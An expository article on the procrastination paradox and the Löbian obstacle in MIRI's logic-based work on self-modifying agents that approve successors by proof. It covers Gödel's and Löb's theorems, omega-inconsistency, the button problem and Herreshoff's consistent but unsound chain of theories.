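# The Procrastination Paradox and Other Failures of Self-Trusting Formal Agents

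## Agents that act on proofs and build successors

The procrastination paradox is a failure of idealised agents that reason by formal proof and trust the proofs of the agents that come after them. Such an agent puts off a task because it has proved that some later agent will do it. Every later agent reasons the same way, so none of them ever does it. The paradox came out of work in the early 2010s at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, on how a machine that rewrites its own code could justify the rewrites by proof.

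An agent that trusts its successors' proofs too freely can justify terrible decisions, including endless delay. But if it sticks to an ordinary, well-tested theory such as standard set theory, it cannot justify even a rewrite that changes almost nothing. Most work on the subject concerns the middle ground between these failures and relies on a handful of results from mathematical logic.

### The rule of action

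*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) introduces the model agent that the later work starts from. The agent has a goal, a list of possible actions and a formal theory (a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems). It may take an action only after proving in this theory that the action will either achieve the goal or leave things undisturbed. If it finds no such proof, it does nothing.

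Building another agent is an action, so the same rule applies to it. The rule also applies when an agent rewrites its own code, since the program that runs afterwards is in effect a new agent. A *successor* is an agent that an earlier agent builds, or turns into, to pursue the same goal. "Tiling" agents approve the construction of agents very like themselves, which approve further agents like themselves, in a repeating pattern.

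In the post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky argues for proof, rather than the testing that most engineering relies on, because small risks accumulate over a long line of successors. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a thousand rewrites is about 63 percent. Risk does not accumulate this way with proofs, because if the axioms are true, the thousandth theorem is as safe as the first. The proofs would also concern code running on a computer chip, a highly deterministic environment.

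The announcement calls the paper's content "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" but defends it by comparison with chess. A method for perfect play with infinite computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, but someone who can't describe even that method is confused about the game. One reader replied that Yudkowsky also had to show that the paper's model was more than one of, say, ten billion equally likely designs for an AI. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, partly answer this objection. They argue that formal logic is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, whatever one uses for the rest of the world, and that much the same difficulties recur in at least one system that replaces proofs with probabilities. The model has since moved a little closer to practice. Amin (2026), in *A Rational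 Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a working interpreter that accepts changes to its own evaluation rules only when they come with a machine-checked proof.

### Why approving a successor takes soundness

Let the parent reason in a theory T and the proposed successor in a theory T′, and call an action *safe* if it achieves the goal or leaves things undisturbed. To build the successor, the parent needs a T-proof that building it is safe. The natural argument goes like this:

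1. The parent reads the successor's source code and proves that the successor acts only after finding a T′-proof that the action is safe.
2. So, whatever action b the successor takes, T′ proves "b is safe".
3. So, whatever action b the successor takes, b is safe.
4. If the successor takes no action, it disturbs nothing.
5. So building the successor is safe.

The gap is at step 3. The parent can establish steps 1 and 2 by inspecting the program, since both are facts about it. Step 3 infers "b is safe" from "there is a T′-proof that b is safe", and nothing in the source code justifies that inference. For example, if T′ were inconsistent, it would prove every action safe, and the successor could take any action while still obeying its rule.

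For a single action, the parent could close the gap by finding the successor's proof and checking that it is also valid in T. But the parent doesn't know which actions will come up. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, point out that if a parent could check what its successor would do in every situation, it would already know all the successor's choices, and the successor would not be smarter in any way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for humans to predict agents smarter than themselves. So the parent has to reason about all the successor's possible actions at once, which requires the general principle "for every b, if T′ proves that b is safe, then b is safe".

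The *soundness schema* for T′ extends this from safety to everything T′ can express. It has one axiom for each sentence φ: "if T′ proves φ, then φ". It needs infinitely many axioms because a theory of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences, so it cannot state "everything T′ proves is true" in a single sentence. Step 3 uses the version for properties, in which numbers can stand for actions: for every number n, if T′ proves that n has the property, then n has it. Trusting T′ means believing these axioms.

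Fallenstein and Soares find the same gap in a different design, so it is less likely to be a product of one design's details. Their agent has a fallback action, which may be to do nothing, and a clever component, the suggester, that its programmers do not fully trust. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback, which is why the programmers build it. To justify building a successor of the same design in the same way, the agent needs "whatever T′ proves is true" as an axiom.

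### Proofs as numbers

Explaining why a theory can't simply adopt these axioms requires knowing how a theory about numbers can contain statements about proofs. The standard example of a theory about numbers is *Peano arithmetic*, or PA. It has symbols for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and a few axioms that fix how these behave. It also has the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and the property always carries over from a number to the next one, then every number has it. PA contains one induction axiom for each property that its language can express.

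Kurt Gödel coded proofs as numbers. He gave each symbol a code number and used these to compute codes for formulas, which are strings of symbols, and for proofs, which are sequences of formulas. The translation is mechanical in both directions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains. So "p codes a proof of the formula with code f" is a relation between two numbers that a computer can check and PA can express. "PA proves φ" becomes the arithmetic sentence *some number codes a PA-proof of φ*, and "PA is consistent" becomes *no number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1*. The same method works for any theory whose axioms a machine can recognise, including the theories of the parent and the successor.

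By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that contains basic arithmetic proves its own consistency. The proof uses a sentence G that the theory proves equivalent to "the theory does not prove G". If the theory proved G, it would also prove that it proves G. That is equivalent to the negation of G, so the theory would be inconsistent. Hence, if the theory is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. This argument is elementary enough to formalize in the theory, which therefore proves "if this theory is consistent, then G". If the theory also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which no consistent theory does.

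### Consistent, omega-consistent, sound

A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction. It is *sound* if it proves only sentences that are true of the ordinary natural numbers, 0, 1, 2 and so on. A consistent theory can be unsound. For example, adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a consistent theory. If it led to a contradiction, PA alone would refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. But the added axiom is false, so an agent could reason in this theory forever without meeting a contradiction, even though it was relying on a false axiom.

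The theory proves that some number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1. For each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, it also proves that the number does not code such a proof, because checking each one is a routine computation. Logicians call a theory *omega-inconsistent* if it proves that some number has a property but also refutes the property for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, and *omega-consistent* if it never does this. Omega-inconsistency does not by itself produce a contradiction, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the refutations.

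For theories in the language of arithmetic, soundness implies omega-consistency, which implies consistency. Neither converse holds. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a theory that is consistent but omega-inconsistent. Adding the false axiom "PA is omega-inconsistent" instead gives a theory that is omega-consistent but unsound.

Every consistent theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold, even if the theory is omega-inconsistent. The *standard model* of arithmetic is the ordinary natural numbers. A *nonstandard model* also has elements larger than every ordinary number, and an omega-inconsistent theory of arithmetic has only models of this kind. A nonstandard model of PA is like a calendar that starts with day 0, day 1, day 2, and so on without end, followed by further days that can't be reached by counting from day 0. Each of these late days has a day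 before it and a day after it, so there is no first late day, and all the axioms of PA hold of the whole calendar. In a model of PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", the number that codes the proof of 0 = 1 is one of the late days.

An omega-inconsistent theory has only nonstandard models. Such a theory can prove, without contradiction, that an event happens on some day, even when the only day left for it is a nonstandard one that never comes. This is a serious problem for an agent whose only goal is that somebody press a button some day.

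How much harm an unsound theory can do depends on the form of the sentences it gets wrong. Three forms come up constantly:

- A *Pi-1* sentence has the form "every number has it", for a property that a computer can check number by number. Fallenstein and Soares give an everyday case: at every time, the AI has not destroyed the world up to that time. An arithmetical one is "no number codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1".
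- A *Sigma-1* sentence has the form "some number has it", again for a checkable property. The parcel arrives some day. Or, in arithmetic: some number codes a PA-proof of φ.
- A *Sigma-2* sentence has the form "for some x, every y stands in this relation to x". From some day on, the tap never drips again. Or: beyond some number there are no more twin primes, pairs like 11 and 13 that differ by two.

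If a Sigma-1 sentence is true, a search through 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find an instance, and the computation that confirms the instance amounts to a proof. PA therefore proves every true Sigma-1 sentence. It also refutes every false Pi-1 sentence, because a computation can confirm a counterexample. But no finite search is guaranteed to confirm a true Sigma-2 sentence or refute a false one.

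A consistent theory that extends PA cannot prove a false Pi-1 sentence, because PA already refutes every such sentence. It can, however, prove a false Sigma-1 sentence, such as "PA is inconsistent." A parent that only wants certain disasters never to happen could therefore rely on a proof that its successor's theory is consistent, but a parent that wants something to get done needs more than a consistency proof.

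### Löb's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

Gödel's second theorem prevents the parent from handing on its own theory, so that T′ = T, and trusting the successor because it trusts itself. Soares and Fallenstein spell out the reasoning one would like the parent to use: the successor reasons much as I do, my own reasoning is sound, so the successor's is sound as well. If T includes its own soundness schema, substituting "0 = 1" for φ gives the axiom "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T refutes 0 = 1, this amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which is the consistency of T. Fallenstein and Soares note that a standard construction yields a theory that includes its own soundness schema, but every such theory is inconsistent.

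Löb's theorem also prevents T from dropping the instance of the schema about 0 = 1 and keeping only the useful ones, those about actions. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what one can say about sentences that assert their own provability. Martin Löb's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, was that PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ" only when it already proves φ. The theorem also holds for stronger theories of the usual kind.

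Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add the negation of φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. But T fails to prove φ exactly when adding the negation of φ causes no contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. The negation of φ therefore contradicts T, so T proves φ.

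If T contained "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for each action b, then by Löb's theorem T would prove every action safe, and the agent could take any of them. In the version with the suggester, the agent would prove that every action is at least as good as the fallback or, as Fallenstein and Soares put it, that the fallback is the worst of all possible policies.

Loosening the rule of action doesn't help. Suppose the agent may take any *acceptable* action, where an action is acceptable if it is either safe or provably acceptable. A chain of proofs about proofs then need not end in a proof of safety. T can prove from the definition that whatever is provably acceptable is acceptable, so by Löb's theorem T proves that every action is acceptable, including the disastrous ones. For an unsafe action, the definition reduces to Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability.

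The remaining option is to give the successor a different theory. A stronger theory doesn't help if T can prove that it contains T, because trusting the stronger theory would mean trusting T as well. So the successor gets a weaker one. In the simplest scheme, T0 is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T1 is T0 plus the soundness schema for T0, T2 is T1 plus the soundness schema for T1, and so on. (These theories are all consistent if ZFC is consistent with the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set that logicians commonly assume exists.) An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T0 and can't justify another rewrite by the same argument.

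This is the *Löbian obstacle*. A consistent theory containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own soundness schema, so an agent that uses it cannot trust an equal in this way. Starting on a higher rung only delays the end of the line of successors. Logicians use ordinals, which continue the count past all the finite numbers, to extend the ladder beyond its finite rungs. But an agent on the first infinite rung must choose a particular lower rung for its successor, such as the millionth, and only finitely many rungs lie below that one. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every line of trusted successors on such a ladder ends.

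The descent to weaker theories also loses substantive mathematical theorems. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, one per turn, and the tree grows new copies of the part near each cut. For each particular height, PA proves that the player wins against every hydra of that height, whatever computable rule the player follows, but it does not prove that the player wins at all heights. Adding the soundness schema for PA, in its version for properties, immediately gives the general theorem. A parent with this stronger theory could prove the theorem, but the successor it can trust could not.

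The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial, meets the same obstacle. It cannot prove the consistency of a rewritten version that checks proofs in the same theory. Fallenstein and Soares find a second problem. The machine must prove that a rewrite would do better than its default, which is to continue as a proof-checking machine. But it can't rule out that the default machine uses an inconsistent theory, in which case that machine might accept a proof of anything and happen to adopt the best possible policy. The Gödel machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite does strictly better.

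Some later work does not use proof-based agents. For example, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility approve successors like themselves. A proof-based solution has to meet two demands from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Each agent in an endless sequence must be able to approve the next, and every successor must keep at least the mathematical strength of the theory that the designers started from. Fallenstein and Soares warn that a good solution must also not reintroduce the procrastination paradox, which an agent that cannot trust its successors avoids because it cannot prove that it may leave the work to them.

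## Agents that each leave the button to the next

One button and an endless line of agents are enough to produce the paradox. Each time step 0, 1, 2 and so on has its own agent, which can either press the button during that step or leave it alone. The agents' shared goal is for at least one of them to press the button at some time. A press in step 5,000 counts as much as a press in step 0, and extra presses do no harm.

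Suppose that pressing the button takes a little effort, so an agent prefers to wait if it can be sure that a later agent will press. Under the tiling model's rule of action, being sure means having a proof. Agent n therefore looks for a proof, in its own theory, that a later agent presses the button. It waits if such a proof exists and presses otherwise. This rule seems safe, because an agent that presses has achieved the goal and an agent that waits has a proof that a later agent will press.

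This is the *button problem*. Whether any agent ever presses the button depends on which theories the agents use, and in particular on whether each agent trusts the next agent's theory.

### The sentence P(n)

Let T(n) be the theory that agent n uses, and let each of these theories contain PA. Let P(n) be the sentence "agent n presses". The agents' rule then becomes:

P(n) holds exactly when T(n) does not prove "for some k greater than n, P(k)".

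The sentence in quotation marks means that some agent after agent n presses the button. The definition of P refers to P itself and has no base case. Agent 0's choice depends on what T0 proves about agents 1, 2, 3 and so on, whose choices depend on what their own theories prove about still later agents. Gödel's coding handles this as it handles the sentence G. A formula can refer to its own code number, so there is a formula P for which PA proves the equivalence above for every n. The agents are still idealisations, because no program can determine for every sentence whether it has a proof.

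If a computer can recognise the axioms of each theory, P(n) is a Pi-1 sentence, because it states that no number codes a certain proof. "Somebody presses" is then Sigma-2, because it states that for some agent k, no number codes a certain proof. For a real button, a Sigma-1 sentence would be enough, since an observer can see a press when it happens. In the model, each press depends on the outcome of an unlimited search, which adds the second quantifier. Since a computation can't always show that a false Sigma-2 sentence is false, a theory can prove that somebody presses when nobody does and still be consistent.

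### All agents share a theory that does not trust itself

In the first version, every agent uses the same consistent theory T, such as PA or ZFC, with no axioms asserting that T is sound. Suppose T proved "some agent after agent n presses the button".

1. An agent presses only if there is a certain sentence that T does not prove.
2. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a theory that fails to prove even one sentence is consistent. (The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* lists this among the equivalent ways to define consistency.)
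3. So if somebody after agent n presses, T is consistent.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are elementary enough to carry out in T. So if T proved that somebody after agent n presses, it would also prove that T is consistent.

By Gödel's second theorem, T does not prove this. Agent n therefore has no proof that a later agent will press the button, so it presses the button itself. This holds for every n, including 0, so the first agent presses the button and achieves the goal in the first step.

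If T is consistent, then every agent presses. PA proves Gödel's theorem about T, which says that if T is consistent, T does not prove its own consistency. It follows that a consistent T does not prove "somebody after agent n presses", so agent n presses. PA therefore proves that P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on are each equivalent to "T is consistent", and so to one another.

The agents get the right result for a poor reason. Agent 0 presses the button because it can't rule out that T is inconsistent, in which case every later agent would find a worthless proof and wait. It has not worked out that somebody has to go first. Agent 1 would in fact press if agent 0 did not, yet agent 0 would cross a city to reach the button even if agent 1 were standing beside it.

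Computer scientists had met a similar puzzle in the theory of communication protocols. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* considers a sender that has to get one bit to a receiver over a channel that can lose messages. In each round the sender transmits the bit unless it believes that the receiver would eventually believe the right value even if the sender skipped that round. A sender that counts on its own later transmissions could skip this round, and then skip the next for the same reason. The paper calls this the procrastinator paradox and illustrates it with washing the dishes. It resolves the paradox by having the sender assume that it will never do what it does not do now. With that assumption, one can prove by induction on the number of rounds that the sender transmits in every round.

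The assumption is more pessimistic than the facts warrant, since a sender that transmits in every round would very likely make up for a skipped one. Similarly, each agent that shares T acts as if no later agent will press the button, even though all of them would.

### All agents share a theory that trusts itself

If T contains its own soundness schema, every agent trusts its successors completely, but by Löb's theorem T is inconsistent and proves every sentence. For every n, it therefore proves that some agent after agent n presses the button, so every agent waits and nobody presses. T also proves that nobody ever presses and that pressing would be harmful.

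One can reach the contradiction from the button problem itself, without going through Löb's theorem:

1. Reason in T. By the rule, agent n+1 either presses or has a T-proof that somebody after it presses. If it has the proof, then by the soundness schema somebody after it does press. Either way, somebody after agent n presses.
2. So T proves "somebody after agent n presses", whichever agent n is. Every agent therefore waits.
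3. The argument in steps 1 and 2 is the same for every n and uses only facts about T's axioms that T can verify. So T proves "nobody presses".
4. But step 1, applied to agent 0, is a proof in T that somebody presses.

Step 3 requires T to prove, as a single statement about all the agents, that each agent's theory trusts the next agent's. This is trivial when the agents all share one self-trusting theory, because T can prove what its own axioms are.

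### Each theory trusts the next

Löb's theorem concerns a theory that contains its own soundness schema. It does not directly rule out an endless chain of different theories T0, T1, T2 and so on, in which each contains the soundness schema for the next. Such a chain has no bottom rung, unlike the ladder of theories above ZFC, so it would seem to let designers build agents that can each approve the next. The post *Waterfall Truth Predicates* describes the effect of such chains as an "illusion of self-trust".

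Agent n can now reason as follows, entirely within T(n):

1. Agent n+1 follows the rule. So either it presses, or T(n+1) proves that somebody after agent n+1 presses.
2. If agent n+1 presses, then somebody after agent n presses.
3. If T(n+1) proves that somebody after agent n+1 presses, then, since T(n+1) is sound, somebody after agent n+1 does press. That agent also comes after agent n.
4. So somebody after agent n presses.

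Agent n has a proof that some agent will press the button, so it waits. The same argument works for every n, so every agent has such a proof and waits, and none of them ever presses the button.

Nobody presses the button, as in the version with one self-trusting theory, but here, if the chain is consistent, no agent ever derives a contradiction. Each proof is finite and valid, and none assumes its own conclusion. The error is in the axioms. T0 contains the axiom "if T1 proves that somebody after agent 1 presses, then somebody after agent 1 presses". This is false, because T1 proves that somebody after agent 1 presses, and nobody does. Each later theory contains a false axiom of the same form about the theory after it.

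The added trust causes this failure. The agents that shared plain PA pressed the button in the first step. The agents in the chain can prove everything PA proves and more, and because of the extra theorems they never press it.

### The procrastination theorem

Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong turned this failure into a general theorem. They proved that if T0, T1, T2, ... is an infinite sequence of theories that contain PA, and each proves the soundness schema for the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. Yudkowsky wrote up the theorem in *The Procrastination Paradox*, one of seven brief technical reports that MIRI released after its December 2013 research workshop.

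The agents' own reasoning shows that, for every n, T(n) proves "somebody after agent n presses". That sentence is false in the standard model, the ordinary natural numbers, because every agent 0, 1, 2 and so on has such a proof and waits. The standard model is therefore not a model of T(n), so if T(n) is consistent, all its models are nonstandard.

Every model of T(n) does contain an agent who presses the button, but only on one of the late days of the nonstandard calendar.

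The theories are also omega-inconsistent, at least when a computer can produce the axioms of T(k) from the number k. For example, T(17) proves that somebody after agent 17 presses, and PA can check this proof because it is a finite string of symbols. So PA proves "agent 17 does not press", and it proves the same about every other particular agent. T(n) contains PA, so it proves all of these sentences as well as "somebody after agent n presses", which means it refutes every instance of a claim while proving that an instance exists. *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (2022) notes that every sound theory is omega-consistent, so this is a second proof that none of the theories is sound.

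That paper's example of an omega-inconsistent theory is useful to compare with the button problem. It adds the denial of one case of induction to a weak theory of arithmetic: 0 has a certain property, the property always carries over from a number to the next, and yet some number lacks it. The enlarged theory proves that 0 has the property, that 1 has it, and so on, each in finitely many steps, but also that some number lacks it. In the button problem, the property is "this agent does not press". But the theories in the chain contain all of PA's induction axioms, so each proves that there is a first agent to press and cannot also prove that waiting always carries over from one agent to the next.

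Assume that PA can prove that every theory on the list contains PA. Suppose that this imaginary agent, agent k, presses. By the rule, T(k) does not prove that somebody after agent k presses. But the argument in the previous section, which PA can verify, shows that T(k) would prove this if it trusted T(k+1). So T(k) does not trust T(k+1). Since T0 proves that somebody presses, it also proves that some theory on the list does not trust the next one. Every later theory in the chain proves this too. It is false, because the theory at each ordinary number does trust the next one.

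This explains why the most obvious chain, in which each theory is PA plus the soundness schema for the next theory, is no better than a theory that trusts itself. The definition is circular, since one needs T1 to define T0, T2 to define T1 and so on, but Stiennon's *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* gives a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits such a definition. PA can prove from the definition that every theory in the sequence trusts the next. T0 therefore proves that the chain of trust never ends, and by the argument just given it also proves the opposite. The same is true of every later theory, so all the theories in the sequence are inconsistent. In a consistent chain, no theory can prove that the chain never ends. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found such a chain, but its theories are unsound, as Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely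 descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*.

### Lists that arithmetic can describe

The proof of the theorem assumes that the list of theories can be defined in arithmetic. P(n) refers to "the theory of agent n" for an arbitrary n, so some formula of arithmetic has to pick out the nth theory on the list. Most lists have no such formula, because there are uncountably many infinite lists of theories and only countably many formulas. The proof does not apply to those lists. The theorem as first stated left out this assumption. A reader pointed out the omission to Fallenstein, who agreed.

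The gap is of little use for building agents. The designer of the first agent has to specify each successor's theory in a finite program, so the list of theories has to be computable, and arithmetic can describe every computable list. The reader also made this point.

The reader also argued that a computable list could never have been useful, because one could always collapse it into a single theory. This argument has some merit. If T(n+1) proves a sentence, PA can check the proof, so T(n) proves that T(n+1) proves it, and by the soundness schema T(n) proves the sentence itself. Each theory therefore contains the next, and T0 contains them all, so an agent seems to have no reason to use T1 when it could use T0.

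Fallenstein replied that this argument would rule out every sound theory, since any sound theory becomes stronger when you add the axiom that it is consistent. The list offers a choice of successors. An agent that uses T0 can justify building one that uses T1, but not another that uses T0. Fallenstein's reply seems right, so the problem with these chains is that their theories are false. If a chain of true theories had the same property, its redundancy would be no reason to reject it.

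### Recursion without a base case

To a programmer, the agents' reasoning looks like infinite recursion. A function that computes its value at n from its value at n+1, with no stopping case, never returns. Similarly, each agent relies on a later agent to press the button, and none of them ever presses it. On this view, the agents have made an invalid inference, and there is no paradox. The remedy is to make sure the deferral has to end, either by making the line of agents finite or by having the first agent set a counter that runs down.

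This correctly describes the whole line of agents, but it doesn't identify an error by any one of them. Agent n's proof is a valid derivation in T(n). The missing base case shows up only when all the proofs are considered together, and the rule of action requires each agent to check only its own. To notice the problem, an agent would have to question an axiom, and the rule gives it no way to do that.

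The remedy does work, as an example using the ladder of theories above ZFC shows. Agent 0 uses the theory seven rungs above ZFC, agent 1 uses the theory six rungs above, and so on down to agent 7, which uses ZFC itself, as does every later agent. From agent 7 onwards the line is the same as in the version without self-trust, so if ZFC is consistent, agent 7 presses. Agent 6 uses ZFC plus the soundness schema for ZFC. It can prove that ZFC is consistent, and therefore that agent 7 presses, so it waits. Agents 0 to 5 can also prove that agent 7 presses, because their theories contain agent 6's, so they wait too. All seven are right to leave the button to a later agent, since agent 7 presses it in step 7.

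So the base case is the agent that can no longer trust its successor. Starting the chain at a higher level only delays pressing the button. The objection is correct that a base case prevents procrastination, but having one means giving up the endless line of trusting successors that the chain was meant to provide.

Another attempted repair relies on the fact that a successor proves sentences one step later than its parent. When the successor's theory proves a sentence, the parent may infer only the version with every time shifted forward by one step. As a general rule, this leads to a contradiction. The successor's theory proves that some time t equals 0, so the parent can infer that some t+1 equals 0, which is impossible.

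One can restrict the rule to the goal alone, and state the goal as "at some time somebody presses the button, and nobody pressed it in the step before". This avoids the contradiction, but the parent still delays. If the goal holds with its times moved one step later, then there is a first press later in the line, so the goal also holds as originally stated. The parent can therefore still prove the goal without pressing the button itself.

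### Endless lines and real machines

The other common objection is that no real line of agents is endless, so a wrong answer in this impossible situation shouldn't count against this method of reasoning. Many other methods also break down when a decision-maker has unlimited time and can always wait a little longer.

The paradox disappears if the agents know that the line is finite. Suppose they can all prove that agent 1,000 is the last. Agent 1,000 has nobody to leave the button to, so it presses, provided that its theory is consistent. Agent 999 trusts that theory, proves that agent 1,000 presses, and waits. Every earlier agent does the same. Waiting until the last possible moment is a poor policy for anything important, but it still achieves the goal. One can also change the goal so that later presses count for less, which gives an agent a reason to act early.

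The agents' decisions depend on what they can prove about the line, and their theories can be wrong about its length. Suppose the theories describe an endless line but the universe ends after step 1,000. Every agent up to that point waits, for the same reasons as before, and nobody presses the button. A finite universe therefore doesn't prevent the failure by itself. An agent that leaves open whether it will have a successor is safer. The proof begins with the claim that agent n+1 either presses or has a proof, and an agent can't make that claim if it can't show that agent n+1 will exist.

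Fallenstein and Soares give another answer to the objection. A person in agent 0's place sees at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it now, even if the line of agents is endless. The reasoning behind that conclusion is good, whatever it is, and the formal agent lacks it. If the formalism leaves out something this basic in a problem with one button, it is hard to be confident in it for problems whose answers nobody can see in advance.

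Like Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein draw a comparison with chess, using its history as a precedent for studying situations that no machine will ever face. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while a position does not dictate the next move. Claude Shannon's 1950 description of chess as a search through a tree of possible moves showed what was wrong with Poe's argument, even though nobody can build the full tree.

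One researcher accepted the mathematics but still found the paradox hard to take seriously, on the grounds that infinite situations are so unlikely and so many systems of reasoning go wrong in them. People also have no experience of endless lines of agents, so their intuitions about them may not be a good standard.

Comparing the versions gives a better reason to take the paradox seriously than the appeal to intuition does. All of them have the same goal, the same rule and an endless line of agents. With a consistent theory that trusts nobody, the first agent presses the button at once. With a ladder on which trust runs out, some agent presses it after a known delay. The button stays unpressed only when every agent trusts the next and the trust never runs out, so endless time alone does not produce this failure.

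## A chain of theories that is consistent but false

An endless chain of trusting theories can be consistent only if no theory in it can prove that the trust goes on forever. Marcello Herreshoff found such a chain, which he and Yudkowsky describe in their paper on tiling agents. An agent that uses one of Herreshoff's theories can approve a successor that uses the next theory, and this can continue without end. The procrastination theorem implies that the theories can't all be true, and each of them proves the false statement that standard set theory contains a contradiction.

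### The plain chain is one theory repeated

The plain chain, in which each theory is just PA plus the soundness schema for the next, is inconsistent, and one can see why without the button problem. The theories' definitions differ only in their indices, so raising every index by one seems to turn a proof in T0 into a proof in T1. Where the T0-proof uses an axiom about T1, the new proof uses the matching axiom about T2. If the T0-proof ends in 0 = 1, so does the new one, because that sentence doesn't mention any theory.

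T0 can use this shift to reason about itself:

1. If T0 proves 0 = 1, then T1 proves 0 = 1, by the shift.
2. If T1 proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1, by the soundness schema for T1.
3. But 0 is not 1, so T0 does not prove 0 = 1.

T0 has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. The same argument applies to every other theory in the chain.

Making the shift rigorous takes some care, because a proof may also do arithmetic with the theories' numbers, and relabelling could invalidate it. A corollary in Stiennon's note reaches the same result without relabelling. It uses a single theory U, which consists of PA and U's own soundness schema. The list U, U, U, … fits the definition of the plain chain, because each entry is PA plus the soundness schema for the next entry. Only one list fits that definition, so every theory in the plain chain is U, which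 is inconsistent because it includes its own soundness schema.

### A condition on every link

Herreshoff's repair makes each theory's trust conditional. The condition concerns ZF, which is the set theory ZFC without one of its axioms, the axiom of choice. Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a ZF-proof of a contradiction". T(n) is then PA plus, for each sentence φ, the axiom:

If C(n), then if T(n+1) proves φ, then φ.

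(As before, the full version also covers properties of numbers.)

Suppose agent 5 is considering a successor that uses T6. It decodes the number 5 and checks that it does not code a ZF-proof of a contradiction. This calculation amounts to a PA-proof of C(5), so agent 5 can drop the condition from its axioms and is left with the whole soundness schema for T6. It can then approve the successor by the usual argument. Agent 6 does the same with the number 6 and the theory T7. If ZF is consistent, every number passes the check, so every agent in the sequence can approve its successor.

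PA proves C(0), C(1), C(2) and every other particular case, but it does not prove "C(n) holds for every n". That sentence means that ZF is consistent. ZF proves everything that PA proves, so if PA proved that ZF was consistent, ZF would prove it too, and by Gödel's theorem ZF would be inconsistent. Similarly, PA proves that the hydra game ends for each particular starting hydra, but not that it ends for every starting hydra.

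This gap blocks the shift because a T0-proof can contain reasoning about T1-proofs, which can contain reasoning about T2-proofs, and so on to any depth. To show that every possible T0-proof has a counterpart in T1, T0 would have to prove the conditions for all depths at once, but it can only prove them one at a time.

The repaired chain meets both of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's demands. Agents can go on approving their successors forever, and the theories never fall below a fixed level of strength. Every theory in the chain trusts the next one, which contains PA, so each proves the soundness schema for PA. All the agents can therefore prove the general hydra theorem, whereas on the descending ladder some successor eventually cannot.

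The condition C(n) must be about a theory much stronger than PA. If it were about contradictions in PA, T0 could prove all the conditions in one step, because T0 trusts PA and so proves that PA is consistent. The chain would then collapse like the plain one.

### The first bad line

Herreshoff's chain is consistent if ZF is. The proof relies on a notion of truth for sentences of arithmetic, which PA cannot define for its own language, so it uses a somewhat stronger theory, here called PA+. PA+ adds the word "true" to PA, with axioms that fix how the truth of a sentence depends on the truth of its parts, and allows induction on properties that involve truth.

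PA+ can reason as follows:

1. Suppose T0 proves 0 = 1. The proof is a finite list of lines, and its last line is false. So it has a first false line.
2. The rules of logic never lead from true lines to a false one, so the first false line is an axiom. The axioms of PA are true. The bad line must therefore be one of the new axioms, "if C(0), then if T1 proves φ, then φ".
3. Such an axiom is false only if C(0) holds, T1 proves φ, and φ is false.
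4. So T1 has a proof that ends in a false line. That proof also has a first false line, and by the same reasoning C(1) holds and T2 proves something false.
5. By induction, C(n) holds for every n, so ZF is consistent.

PA+ thus proves "if T0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". Suppose T0 were inconsistent. PA+ would prove this, since the derivation of a contradiction can be checked line by line, and so PA+ would also prove that ZF is consistent. ZF can define truth for sentences of arithmetic, so it proves every arithmetical sentence that PA+ proves. ZF would then prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T0 is too, and so are all the later theories, because T0 contains them.

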